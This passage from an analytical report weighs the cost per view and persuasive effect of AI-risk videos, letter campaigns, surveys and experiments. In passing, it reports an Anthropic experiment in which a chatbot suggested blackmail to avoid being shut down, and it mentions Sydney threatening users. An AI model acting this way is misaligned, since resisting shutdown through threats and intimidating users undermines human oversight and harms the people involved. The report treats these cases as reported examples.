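Trazzi also disputed his own scores. He said Abramovitch had underestimated his TikTok watch time by a factor of ten, and that the right figure was 4.15 million minutes for $26,000, or about 160 minutes per dollar instead of 18. Abramovitch replied that he had asked for viewer minutes and received views. Multiplying the corrected 160 by Abramovitch's combined weight of 0.1 gives a score of 16. Trazzi preferred a weight of 1.0, which leaves the score at 160. He had first given himself 2.0, then halved it after comparing his fidelity scores with those Abramovitch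 had given other channels.

### Long videos, short videos and bought views

The formula counts one person watching for an hour the same as 60 people watching for a minute each. Several commenters thought that the first minute mattered far more than the hundredth. Abramovitch said he might prefer 100 million people watching a two-minute video to 4 million watching an hour-long one, but would choose the hour-long video if 5 or 6 million people watched it. Those answers imply that he values a minute of the long video at between 55% and 85% of a minute of the short one, so his formula slightly overvalues long videos.

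Michael Dickens, commenting on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, re-ranked the channels without quality weights. He ranked them first by views per dollar, then by the geometric mean of views per dollar and minutes per dollar, after scaling each to its average.

| Channel | Views per dollar | Rank by views | Rank by views and minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's TikTok | 217 | 1 | 5 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 2 | 1 |
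| Species | 35 | 3 | 2 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 4 | 3 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 5 | 4 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| The Inside View (Trazzi's YouTube channel) | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 10 | 10 |

TikTok's rank depends heavily on the measure used, but most of the other ranks hardly change. But Dickens used the original data, and at least one other row is probably wrong. The 17 million views listed for the Future of Life Institute podcast cover the institute's whole channel, including about 12 million for three films on autonomous weapons and nuclear war. Trazzi counted about 1 million views for the podcast itself. If the $500,000 cost is right, that is 2 views per dollar, which would move the podcast from fourth place to ninth.

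Advertising prices are another way to judge how much a view is worth. Spartz, who makes long videos himself, reported earning about $7 per thousand views on a 40-minute video and $4 on a 10-minute one, and said that short clips earn 10 to 100 times less per view. He took this as a sign that longer videos influence their audiences more, but acknowledged that YouTube shows more advertisements during them.

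Trazzi also complained about paid promotion. Some podcasts buy views, and he said an episode with 20,000 views but only 50 likes has 20 to 40 times fewer likes than normal. Abramovitch and Chen didn't mind, because the costs include the money spent on promotion. Chen agreed that people who arrive through an advertisement are usually less engaged.

Assuming that everyone watches a third of the video causes a more serious problem when views are bought. Suppose a podcaster buys views of a one-hour episode at 3 cents each. Under the 33% assumption, a dollar buys about 660 minutes of watching. If those viewers leave after 15 seconds, as Abramovitch assumed in his own estimate for YouTube advertising, a dollar buys about 8 minutes. This error can only affect channels that didn't send him their real watch time, but he had to estimate watch time for several channels.

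### Exposure is not effect

One commenter compared measuring quality-adjusted viewer minutes to counting the "number of bednets distributed" instead of the cases of malaria prevented. Another suggested the post should have asked about cost per view, because YouTube has no data on whether viewers understood a video or changed their beliefs.

Abramovitch largely agreed. He said that funders really want to buy thought, career changes, protests or letters to the government, and that watch time is an imperfect stand-in for these. He defended using watch time on the grounds that people rarely act after a clip of a minute or less, whereas a long podcast or a book sometimes leads them to act. Someone replied that hardly anyone acts because of any single video, and that a short clip can still be useful because it leads TikTok or YouTube to recommend more on the same subject.

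The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works mainly through newspapers and magazines, estimated that its articles had produced 254 unweighted minutes of reading per dollar. He admitted that his audience figures, mostly taken from circulation, were probably too high. He also recommended surveying people to find out whether they had changed their minds, as his group had done. The weights in the formula can't replace such surveys, because a video could reach the ideal audience with a perfectly clear message without persuading anyone.

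### AI in Context's accounts

80,000 Hours has published unusually full accounts for its channel, AI in Context. The first long video dramatised *AI 2027*, a forecast in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Critics dispute how the video presents that forecast. The second was about when Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, called itself MechaHitler. The team had expected the first video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views, and by late December 2025 it had 8.9 million.

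| | AI 2027 video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Minutes watched per view | 9.4 | 9.3 |
| New subscribers per 1,000 views | 22 | 19 |
| Share of views from outside YouTube | 4% | 1.1% |
| Cost, including staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
| Cost per view | 1.8 cents | 6.4 cents |
| Cost per hour watched, by the team's estimate | $0.11 | $0.39 |

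The minutes per view are the total watch time divided by the number of views. For the first video, 1.4 million hours is 84 million minutes, which divided by 8.9 million views gives 9.4 minutes per view. A forum commenter put the averages at about 10 and 13.5 minutes, apparently from the share of each video that people watched (29% and 35%). The two methods roughly agree on the first video but not on the second, the MechaHitler video, so at least one of the published figures for that video is probably wrong.

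Reported costs also depend on who does the accounting. Aric Floyd, the host, had earlier told Abramovitch that the first video cost $126,000 in total, including about $75,000 of staff time. The later total of $160,000 implies about $110,000 of staff time for the same video.

Nearly all the views came from people who were already on YouTube. 80,000 Hours announced the first video in a newsletter to 500,000 people, but clicks from outside the site accounted for only about 356,000 of the 8.9 million views. The newsletter may have helped by giving the video a strong start. Hank Green urged his followers to watch the second video twice. The team saw no clear rise in views afterwards, though many new subscribers said he had sent them.

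Subscribing is the main thing the team could report viewers doing after they watched. About 197,000 people subscribed after the first video and 50,000 after the second. Trazzi's most popular TikTok clip drew about 11,000 new followers from 1.4 million views, or 8 per thousand, roughly a third of the rate for the AI 2027 video. The first video ended with suggestions for what to do and links to organisations, but the team published no count of how many viewers followed the links, applied for career advice or changed jobs. The team wants viewers to act on what they learned but has not decided what it wants them to do.

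The team also tried to compare the value of an hour of watching with that of an hour of reading the 80,000 Hours website. Viewers are less likely to be the people 80,000 Hours wants to reach, and watching takes less effort than reading, but most viewers would never have found the organisation otherwise. The team thought an hour of watching could reasonably be valued at anywhere from 1/3 to 1/300 of an hour of reading. The first video cost 11 cents per hour watched, or between $0.33 and $33 for the equivalent of an hour of reading. For the second, the range is $1.17 to $117. The team said that even at 1/300, its cost was towards the low end for programmes that 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile.

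That may well be true, but the hundredfold range matters much more than anything in the table. The 1.4 million hours people spent watching the first video could be worth anywhere from fewer than 5,000 to 467,000 hours of reading.

### What view counts leave out

A video's view count depends partly on its title. Spartz made a video about an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and by April 2026 the video had 10 million views. AI in Context also tests several titles and thumbnails after each launch. A better title reaches more people but doesn't make the argument more persuasive, and a more alarming one may attract viewers who want a thrill.

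Adding up views across channels can count the same person several times. Trazzi's impression is that people who watch AI safety videos tend to subscribe to all the channels, and creators can't see how many of their viewers have already watched someone else's video on the same subject. Ten channels with a million views each may have reached far fewer than ten million people.

The published rankings also cover only channels that survived long enough to be ranked. One commenter noted that a funder has to allow for projects that collapsed or never found an audience. If a donor gives five new channels $100,000 each, and one attracts 20 million minutes of viewing while the others attract almost none, the successful channel has produced 200 minutes per dollar, but the donor's average across all five is about 40. The host of Doom Debates complained that counting only past views penalises young channels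 that might grow. Abramovitch declined to include future growth because every creator would have a story about why their channel would grow a lot.

### From views to letters

ControlAI has drawn far more views by paying for collaborations and sponsorship than through its own YouTube channel. All the videos on its channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views in total by April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and an episode of *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. Whether these deals were good value depends on what ControlAI paid.

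ControlAI counts messages to lawmakers as well as views. According to its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), at least 30,000 people had used its tools to send over 160,000 messages to US and UK lawmakers by January 2026. That is about five messages per person, so counting messages overstates how many people took part. ControlAI has since reported more than 195,000 messages. It also worked with creators on 14 videos during the period Miotti covered, but the message total does not show how many senders came from each video.

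Trazzi compared how many emails to lawmakers two videos produced. A small channel called Siliconversations made a video about how quickly viewers could email their representatives, and about 80,000 views led to at least 2,000 emails, or about one for every 40 views. A more polished collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations had about 1.4 million views but led to far fewer emails, according to Trazzi, who had talked to ControlAI about it. Even 2,000 emails would have been only one for every 700 views.

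Trazzi thinks Siliconversations produced more letters because it spent the whole video asking people to write, whereas Rational Animations mostly explained the risk. This is plausible, but the channels also have different audiences. Someone who clicks on *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You* may already be inclined to do something. The Rational Animations video may also have changed more minds despite producing fewer letters.

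### From letters to signatures

In the UK, ControlAI asks members of Parliament and the devolved legislatures to sign a short statement. The statement notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company leaders have called for action on extinction risk, says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed it, according to an assessment co-written by lgonza (2026), of the campaign group Torchbearer Community.

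The assessment is only partly independent. It discloses that some ControlAI staff founded Torchbearer Community and belong to it, that the two groups work together, and that ControlAI commented on a draft and supplied much of the data.

ControlAI has two ways of winning signatures, and the results are very uneven:

| Route | Effort | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings by staff | More than 160 meetings, with about three full-time staff | About 48.5% of politicians who did not already support the campaign |
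| Emails from the public | More than 10,000 emails from UK subscribers | An estimated 5 to 10 in total |

If the 48.5% rate applied to 160 meetings, briefings would account for about 78 signatures. Emails from the public would account for 4% to 8% of the 125 signatures, assuming one signature per 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The rest would have come from politicians who signed without a meeting or before theirs began.

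The letters may still have been useful. The estimate covers only their direct effect, and a politician who has received several worried emails may be more willing to accept a briefing. Most of the emailing also began in the second half of 2025, after the briefings were under way. Sending an email takes a volunteer so little time that even 1,000 of them may take little time in total.

The success rate of the briefings also may not hold for other politicians. The 125 signatories were about 8.9% of all the politicians ControlAI could have approached, which puts the total at roughly 1,400, so ControlAI had met only about one in nine. Politicians who agree to discuss extinction risk with a small nonprofit are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the invitation, so ControlAI shouldn't expect to persuade half of the rest.

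The figures are much less informative about the US, where most of the letters seem to go. About three quarters of ControlAI's mailing list is American, and UK emails are a small fraction of its total messages. ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices, but lgonza gives no American equivalent of the 5 to 10 signatures. So hardly any measured results can be tied to the 160,000 messages in ControlAI's records.

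lgonza also compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judged it among the fastest at recruiting politicians. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law, gathered 246 parliamentary supporters in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI's rate was about 94 a year, on a much less familiar issue. The comparison is fair as far as it goes, but signatures are an early step. ControlAI's supporters have secured two debates in the House of Lords and proposed an amendment that would give ministers emergency powers to shut down data centres or AI systems. When lgonza was writing, the Commons had not yet considered it.

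Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, a campaign that began in 2005, is the best evidence in the comparison that letters can help to change the law. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion, and the Climate Change Act became law in 2008. The campaign also had well over 100 staff, a coalition of more than 100 organisations and a public that already accepted the problem. ControlAI's UK subscribers have sent about one email for every 20 people who wrote letters for the Big Ask, so 5 to 10 signatures is a poor guide to what a campaign as large as the Big Ask might achieve.

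## Before-and-after studies of AI risk articles, videos and talks

Several groups have surveyed people before and after they read an article, watched a video or heard a talk about AI risk. Most found that people were more worried about AI afterward, but it is hard to tell how much of the increase is real and how long it lasts.

### Ten groups of 50

Alexia Georgiadis ran one of these studies for the Existential Risk Observatory, and Otto (2023) reported the results in *Paper Summary*. She recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take surveys, and gave each of ten groups of 50 a different item. Three were videos: a compilation of Elon Musk's warnings, a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie and a CNN segment about Stephen Hawking's fears. The other seven were articles, including pieces from Vox and the Washington Post and three from Dutch newspapers.

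Before and after reading or watching the material, participants listed the events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next century, then estimated the chance that AI would do so. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. About 40% of participants added AI to their list or moved it higher.

Videos did better than articles by an average of 4.8 points. If this is the raw difference in how much estimates rose, videos raised them by about 10 points and articles by about 5. But this comparison includes only three videos, which differed from the articles in much more than format. For instance, all the Dutch-language items were articles, so part of the gap could be a difference between countries.

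The share of people who added AI or moved it up ranged from 26% for the weakest item to 64% for the strongest. With 50 people per group, a result near 40% has a margin of error of about 14 points, and a difference of less than about 19 points between two such items could be due to chance. The strongest and weakest items were 38 points apart, so their effects probably did differ. Most of the others could easily change rank if Georgiadis repeated the study.

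Even when one item really does have a larger effect than another, the reason can be unclear. The CNN segment did especially well, and commenters on Otto's summary disagreed about why. Geoffrey Miller suggested that Hawking's reputation as a genius might explain it. Jakub Kraus replied that the CNBC article was also mostly about Hawking but had unremarkable effects. He added that most of the CNN segment was an interview with the filmmaker James Barrat, whom he considered an excellent speaker.

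### News coverage and support for a pause

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the study with seven news items and 50 Americans for each. It added a question asking participants to rate their concern from 0 to 10.

| Item | Added AI to list or moved it up | Rise in estimated chance of extinction | Rise in concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on stopping AI "going rogue" | 52% | About 8 points | 1.5 |
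| CNN, Stuart Russell on a pause | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus on a pause | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| Time, Yudkowsky on shutting AI down | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Time, Barten and Yampolskiy on uncontrollable AI | Between 30% and 48% | About 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | About 30% | About 4 points | 0.9 |
| Fox News video | About 30% | About 8 points | 0.7 |

The items' ranking depends on the question. The Fox video ranked last for concern but level with The Economist for the estimated chance of extinction. If all seven items were equally effective, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 19 points between the highest and lowest figures in the first column. The actual gap was about 22 points.

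The Observatory thought trust might explain the pattern, since more than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, compared with 55% to 62% for Fox. But the messages also differed, since the Fox video covered the White House's response to worries about AI, while Russell and Marcus argued for a pause. Peter Wildeford, commenting on the research, warned that Prolific's users are liberal and highly educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. A more conservative group might have trusted Fox more and changed their views more.

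In Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium*, the share saying that AI companies should pause training of systems more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months also rose, from 24% to 39%. Support for a government-imposed pause rose from 22% to 35%. After the CNN and CNBC items, 54% wanted the companies to pause, but these respondents had just heard that a pause was necessary, and some may have been repeating it.

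### Awareness over time

The Observatory also compared the answers different groups of Americans gave before seeing anything. In December 2022, 6.9% named AI among the three most likely causes of extinction, and in April 2023, 12.3% did. That is a 78% increase, although the Observatory reported it as 178% in its post.

The Existential Risk Observatory has since repeated the question with new samples of about 300 people. It counts "robots" and "computers" as AI, but not "technology". The share of people who named AI was 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. Chance could easily produce the 3-point rise between 2023 and 2024, but would not easily produce the 10-point rise since December 2025. In *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, Otto called the method rough because some participants contradicted themselves or didn't take the questions seriously.

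These surveys can't separate the effect of campaigns from the effect of the news, but they show the risk of leaving a long gap between two questionnaires. Anyone who had shown people a video in December 2025 and questioned them again in 2026 could have mistaken a general rise in awareness for the video's effect.

### Asking people whether they changed their minds

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson reports a pilot study that tested four short texts on 100 Americans, 25 per text. One text listed worried experts, and another explained how an AI system could follow its goals too literally. A third compared humanity to an eight-year-old who must hire someone to run a trillion-dollar company. The fourth was a story about people gradually losing control of AI.

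Participants spent about three minutes on the whole survey. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks and 81% more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson took this as confirmation that outreach can readily change people's views.

His evidence is weaker than those percentages suggest, because he didn't measure anyone's views beforehand. He asked, "Has this reading impacted your concern about catastrophic risks from AI", and offered five answers:

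- less concerned
- no change
- slightly more concerned
- moderately more concerned
- much more concerned

Someone choosing at random would report more concern 60% of the time. The question also asks people to judge how much the text persuaded them, which they may do badly. A person who was already very worried might choose "much more concerned" to show that they agreed with the text. Of the 100 people, 20 were Wilson's friends and relatives, at least some of whom had heard him talk about AI risk for months.

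The story about losing control did best, averaging 1.88 on a scale from −1 (less concerned) to 3 (much more concerned). The text on literal goals did worst, averaging 1.24. If the four texts were equally good, chance would still produce differences this large about 18% of the time. Wilson also reported a "medium" effect size of 0.228 as a measure of how far the material shifted concern, but that statistic measures how much the four texts differed from one another, not how well they worked overall.

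### An evening at Harvard

The Harvard study is better designed in one respect, because it matched each person's answers from before and after the event. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised objections for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Soares and Kestin reported the results themselves in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

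Attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares summarise as a rise from 50% to 70%. Most attendees (54 of 89) chose the same range both times, while 29 chose a higher range and six chose a lower one.

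| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The trend from newcomers to experts is the most interesting result, but the fall among experts comes from two people. By contrast, the AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* became slightly more concerned after reading, though this could be due to chance.

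This audience was very different from the general public. They had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book whose title predicts that everyone will die, and almost half said they already knew a great deal about the arguments or were experts. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. By comparison, 70% agreed with the same statement in a 2023 national poll, and about 40% did in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates. Only about half of the roughly 180 attendees completed both questionnaires, and those who left early or ignored the second one may have been less impressed.

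Opinion moved the other way at the 2023 Munk Debate, where Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI is an existential threat and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it isn't. A clear majority sided with Bengio and Tegmark at the start, but their opponents had gained 4% of the vote by the end, according to Global Nerdy. A commenter on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* doubted that such a small shift meant much, especially because the voting system failed at the end and some people may never have emailed their votes. Still, Soares had no opponent on stage at Harvard, and the result there might have been different if he had.

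### How a 6.8-point rise could shrink

Georgiadis's main result, the rise from 13.5% to 20.3%, shows how these problems can add up.

**Demand effects.** Georgiadis's participants could easily guess the purpose of the study, and some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. If 5 in every 100 raised their answer by 30 points for this reason, the average would rise by 1.5 points.

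**The study had no comparison group.** The two answers were probably only minutes apart, so outside news is unlikely to explain the rise. But people rarely think about the probability of human extinction, and someone who hurriedly typed 1% might type 5% after a few minutes' thought, whatever they had read in between. A group that read about an unrelated topic, such as coral reefs, would have shown how often this happens. Comparisons between randomly assigned groups can give much smaller results. In *Study Report*, Travis M. found that long descriptions of 16 dangers from AI raised concern by only 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with one-sentence definitions, and the difference was not statistically significant.

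**Self-selection.** Prolific's users choose which surveys to take, and they are better educated than the public. In Georgiadis's study, participants with a bachelor's degree moved about 3 points more than others. If the share of graduates in her sample was 20 percentage points higher than in the general population, this would raise the average change by 0.6 points. Self-selection can also make the measured effect smaller. Many people at the Harvard talk had little room to become more worried, so the same talk might have moved a less convinced audience further.

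Georgiadis measured effects immediately and didn't contact participants again. According to the summary, about half of such effects persisted in earlier research, which would halve any remaining effect.

The table puts these together. The demand effect, the effect of answering twice and the surplus of graduates are invented figures.

| Adjustment | Change | Remaining rise |
|---|---|---|
| Reported result | | 6.8 points |
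| Some people try to please the researcher | −1.5 | 5.3 |
| Answering twice prompts second thoughts | −1.0 | 4.3 |
| Too many graduates in the sample | −0.6 | 3.7 |
| Half the effect fades | Halved | About 1.9 |

Together, these assumptions reduce the estimated effect by almost three quarters, and none of them is extreme. The true effect could also be larger than 1.9 points, since careless participants who typed the same number twice would have hidden some of it. The study's data aren't enough to determine whether the true effect is smaller or larger than the estimate.

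### What these studies are good for

Before-and-after studies are most useful for identifying messages that fail. People who have just read an article and can guess what the researcher hopes to find should be easy to persuade, so a message that barely changes their answers is probably weak. After the Fox News article, participants' stated likelihood of voting in a referendum on a pause rose by just 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10. A campaigner who got that result for a draft script would have good reason to rewrite it.

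Differences between questions or between groups can also be more informative than the overall rise. Georgiadis found that participants became more worried but found no increase in support for military involvement in AI development, so they weren't simply agreeing with everything about AI. At Harvard, newcomers changed their views more than people who knew the arguments well. Social pressure might explain that too, if newcomers feel it more, but researchers can test this specific pattern with random assignment.

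These studies are also cheap. Wilson paid $125.71 for his 80 Prolific participants, and his first 20 volunteers let him check that the surveys worked and the texts made sense. But he tested texts, and Kestin and Soares tested a live event. The latest of these results for video is from April 2023, two years before AI in Context released its first documentary. A team that spends $160,000 on a video could show a rough cut to a few hundred strangers for a small fraction of that, and could show half of them something else for comparison for little more.

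## Randomised experiments on arguments about AI risk

A few researchers have tested arguments about AI risk by randomly assigning people to different messages, which avoids several problems with before-and-after studies. They mostly found that a single message slightly raises concern or perceived danger. But these experiments used text, often very short, so they are only indirect evidence about how a documentary affects beliefs.

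### Four essays and a placebo

In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander asked his readers to read one of five essays, depending on the last digit of their birth date. Four were about AI risk, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a computer simulation. This assignment wasn't strictly random, but it should produce similar groups because a birth date has nothing to do with someone's views on AI. According to *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), average concern about AI risk rose by 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and people who read the AI essays ended up significantly more concerned than people who read the placebo.

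The four AI essays were about equally persuasive, even though one was, by its author's estimate, only a fifth as long as the others. Alexander also asked about separate steps in the argument. Readers became more convinced that a superintelligent AI would turn hostile (from 6.4 to 6.8) and that human-level AI could become superintelligent within a year (from 4.8 to 5.2). Their belief that this would happen within 30 years stayed at 7.3.

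A month later, average concern had dropped by about 0.2 points, and Alexander concluded that roughly two thirds of the effect remained. However, 1,280 of the 3,627 participants did not return for the second survey. If people who disliked the essays were less likely to come back, the effect would seem more persistent than it was.

Demand effects are a bigger worry, because the participants were fans of Alexander's blog. One commenter objected that participants could easily tell the placebo from the essays on AI risk. Alexander replied that some hadn't understood what their essay had to do with AI risk, which suggests the placebo wasn't obvious to everyone. The commenter then asked whether the result would hold up if "someone less beloved" ran the study. Alexander said he might run a follow-up in a year, when he hoped people would have forgotten which essay they had read. His readers also knew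 far more about the subject than the public. About 2% had never heard of the debate, and 60% knew it fairly well. Participants who knew a little about it became 0.8 points more concerned, but he could not reliably distinguish this from the average rise of 0.5.

### Ten arguments and one about music

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, compares arguments more directly. AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, the largest of which had about 500 participants. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI, if humanity developed it, would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was and gave a second estimate.

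Ten of the eleven arguments were real, and the other was a control. AI Impacts introduced the control, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it was only an argument that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

In the largest round, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. Among people who read a real argument, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points, which is small compared with the starting average of 24% (the median was 11%). The rise may also be partly luck. If people who changed their answer were equally likely to raise or lower it, a gap as large as 20% against 15% would occur roughly one time in 15.

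The arguments fell into three rough groups:

- **Most effective:** arguments about ordinary human affairs getting out of hand. People might use AI's power for bad ends, AI might help them build catastrophic tools, or events might move too fast for anyone to control.
- **In the middle:** arguments about new agents, such as AI as a second intelligent species, capable systems with goals unlike ours, or humans losing control because they are inferior.
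- **Least effective:** arguments that AI systems are powerful black boxes, that AI will have very large impacts, that competition will push everyone towards bad outcomes, and that experts are worried.

Two of the real arguments raised estimates less than the control argument, a text about music. With only about 45 people per argument, the exact ranking of the arguments is unreliable. The 1.3-point rise is a before-and-after change, so the difference between the real arguments and the control would be a better estimate of persuasion.

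Participants also rated the music argument the third most compelling. One reader suggested that participants had simply found it a good argument that AI would contribute to music. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was, then cut their estimate of the probability of catastrophe from 26% to 0%. Both results fit Chen and colleagues' warning about judging a message by how persuasive people rate it.

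The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners rely on heavily, did worst of all. The text said that experts gave "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" to human extinction, which gave a participant who had started at 24% a good reason to lower their estimate. The poor result is therefore evidence only against quoting 5% to people who already think the risk is higher. One reader suggested testing individual experts with higher estimates, such as Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio.

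### Counter-arguments and answer formats

In the first round, AI Impacts listed counter-arguments under each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change them. When AI Impacts removed the counter-arguments in later rounds, estimates went up on average.

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, the published list, argues, for example, that AI will intensify competition and that competition can produce outcomes nobody wants. It then gives the counter-argument that AI's effect on the world's many competitive situations is unclear, and leaves it unanswered. Someone who reads both may reasonably end up less worried, especially if they had guessed that the risk was high before thinking about the subject.

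Chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 21 to seven in only about one in 80 surveys. But AI Impacts compared different rounds rather than randomly assigning people within one round to see the counter-arguments or not, so other differences between the rounds could have contributed. One reader proposed adding a response after each counter-argument, which would be a fairer test of a two-sided message because theory predicts that unanswered objections create doubt.

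The answer format also made a big difference. Some participants typed a number, some moved a slider and some clicked a button for a range, such as 5–25%. People using the slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because they couldn't remember or hit exactly the same spot again. People using buttons gave much lower initial estimates. Nathan Young, who helped run the polls, thought the "<1%" and "1–5%" buttons made low answers seem more acceptable.

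Buttons can also make small changes of mind look large in the data. AI Impacts converted each range to a single number, roughly its geometric mean (the square root of the product of its limits), so 1–5% became about 2.2% and 5–25% became about 11.2%. A participant whose estimate rose from 4% to 6% after reading would be recorded as moving by 9 points instead of 2. If one person in seven did this and nobody else changed their answer, the average would rise by 1.3 points, the same as the study's main result.

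### Would examples have helped?

A reader who knew the psychology of argumentation objected that the arguments contained no concrete examples, which could make them seem incomplete. The reader mentioned Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot notorious for threatening users. Describing what Sydney said could make an argument that AI systems might pursue their own goals seem less fanciful.

Ward's experiment gives this objection some support, since stories about individual victims raised concern more than statistics did. Ward and her colleagues kept the stories similar in length and tone, so the difference probably wasn't due to better writing. Their write-up, *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, recommends replacing abstract puzzles, such as asking an AI to copy a strawberry cell by cell, with scenarios that are easier to imagine. In one, AI systems earn money, rent more hardware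 and grow to a "population" of billions.

But Ward measured concern, whereas AI Impacts asked for a probability. A story about a threatening chatbot might make someone more worried about chatbots without changing how likely they think extinction is. Examples might also help some arguments more than others. People can already picture a powerful person doing something terrible, which may be why the arguments about human affairs did well without examples. Examples would probably help the black-box argument more.

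### The distraction hypothesis

Some critics think warnings about extinction do harm even if they persuade people, because the warnings draw attention away from problems AI already causes, including biased decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation. This is called the distraction hypothesis. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

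The hypothesis could be true even if extinction is possible, because newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, and discussing a danger that may never arrive could use up both. Talk of extinction may also suit technology companies, because it makes their products sound powerful and moves the debate from what the companies are doing now to what future systems might do.

Limited attention doesn't prove that there is a trade-off between covering extinction risk and covering present harms. Extra coverage of extinction might replace coverage of sport, or it might lead people who had ignored AI to read about bias as well. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* divides the hypothesis into three factual questions: whether a supposed effect, such as greater prominence for technology executives, has occurred, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether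 it distracts from present harms. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could well be a distraction, but notes that companies show strong concern about immediate harms when these affect their brands.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the hypothesis on individual readers. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, having registered their hypotheses in advance:

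- Study 1 had 3,000 Americans.
- Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in the UK.
- Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

In each study, one group saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risk. A second group saw five about immediate risks, a third saw five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ only in topic.

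Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The capability question asked how likely AI was to cause or be capable of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this mixed what AI was likely to do with what it could do, so they added separate questions on how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be.

The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3, on a scale from 1 to 5. If the distraction hypothesis were true of individual readers, the headlines should also have lowered ratings of immediate harms. The table shows the change in those ratings relative to the control group.

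| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. But Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and at that threshold about three or four would pass by chance even if none were true. The adjusted p-values correct for this.

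Six of the seven changes are increases, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts, although only one of the six is statistically significant. The exception is the impact rating in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points and narrowly missed statistical significance. Study 3 did not reproduce that fall, and it deserves more weight because it was larger and its participants rated every statement, whereas those in Study 2 rated one from each category. Study 3's estimates and p-values imply that any true fall on the three ten-point measures was probably no larger than about 0.2 points.

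Participants in every group also remained more worried about immediate risks than existential ones. They rated immediate risks higher for capability and likelihood, and the two about equal for impact.

### What the headline experiments leave untested

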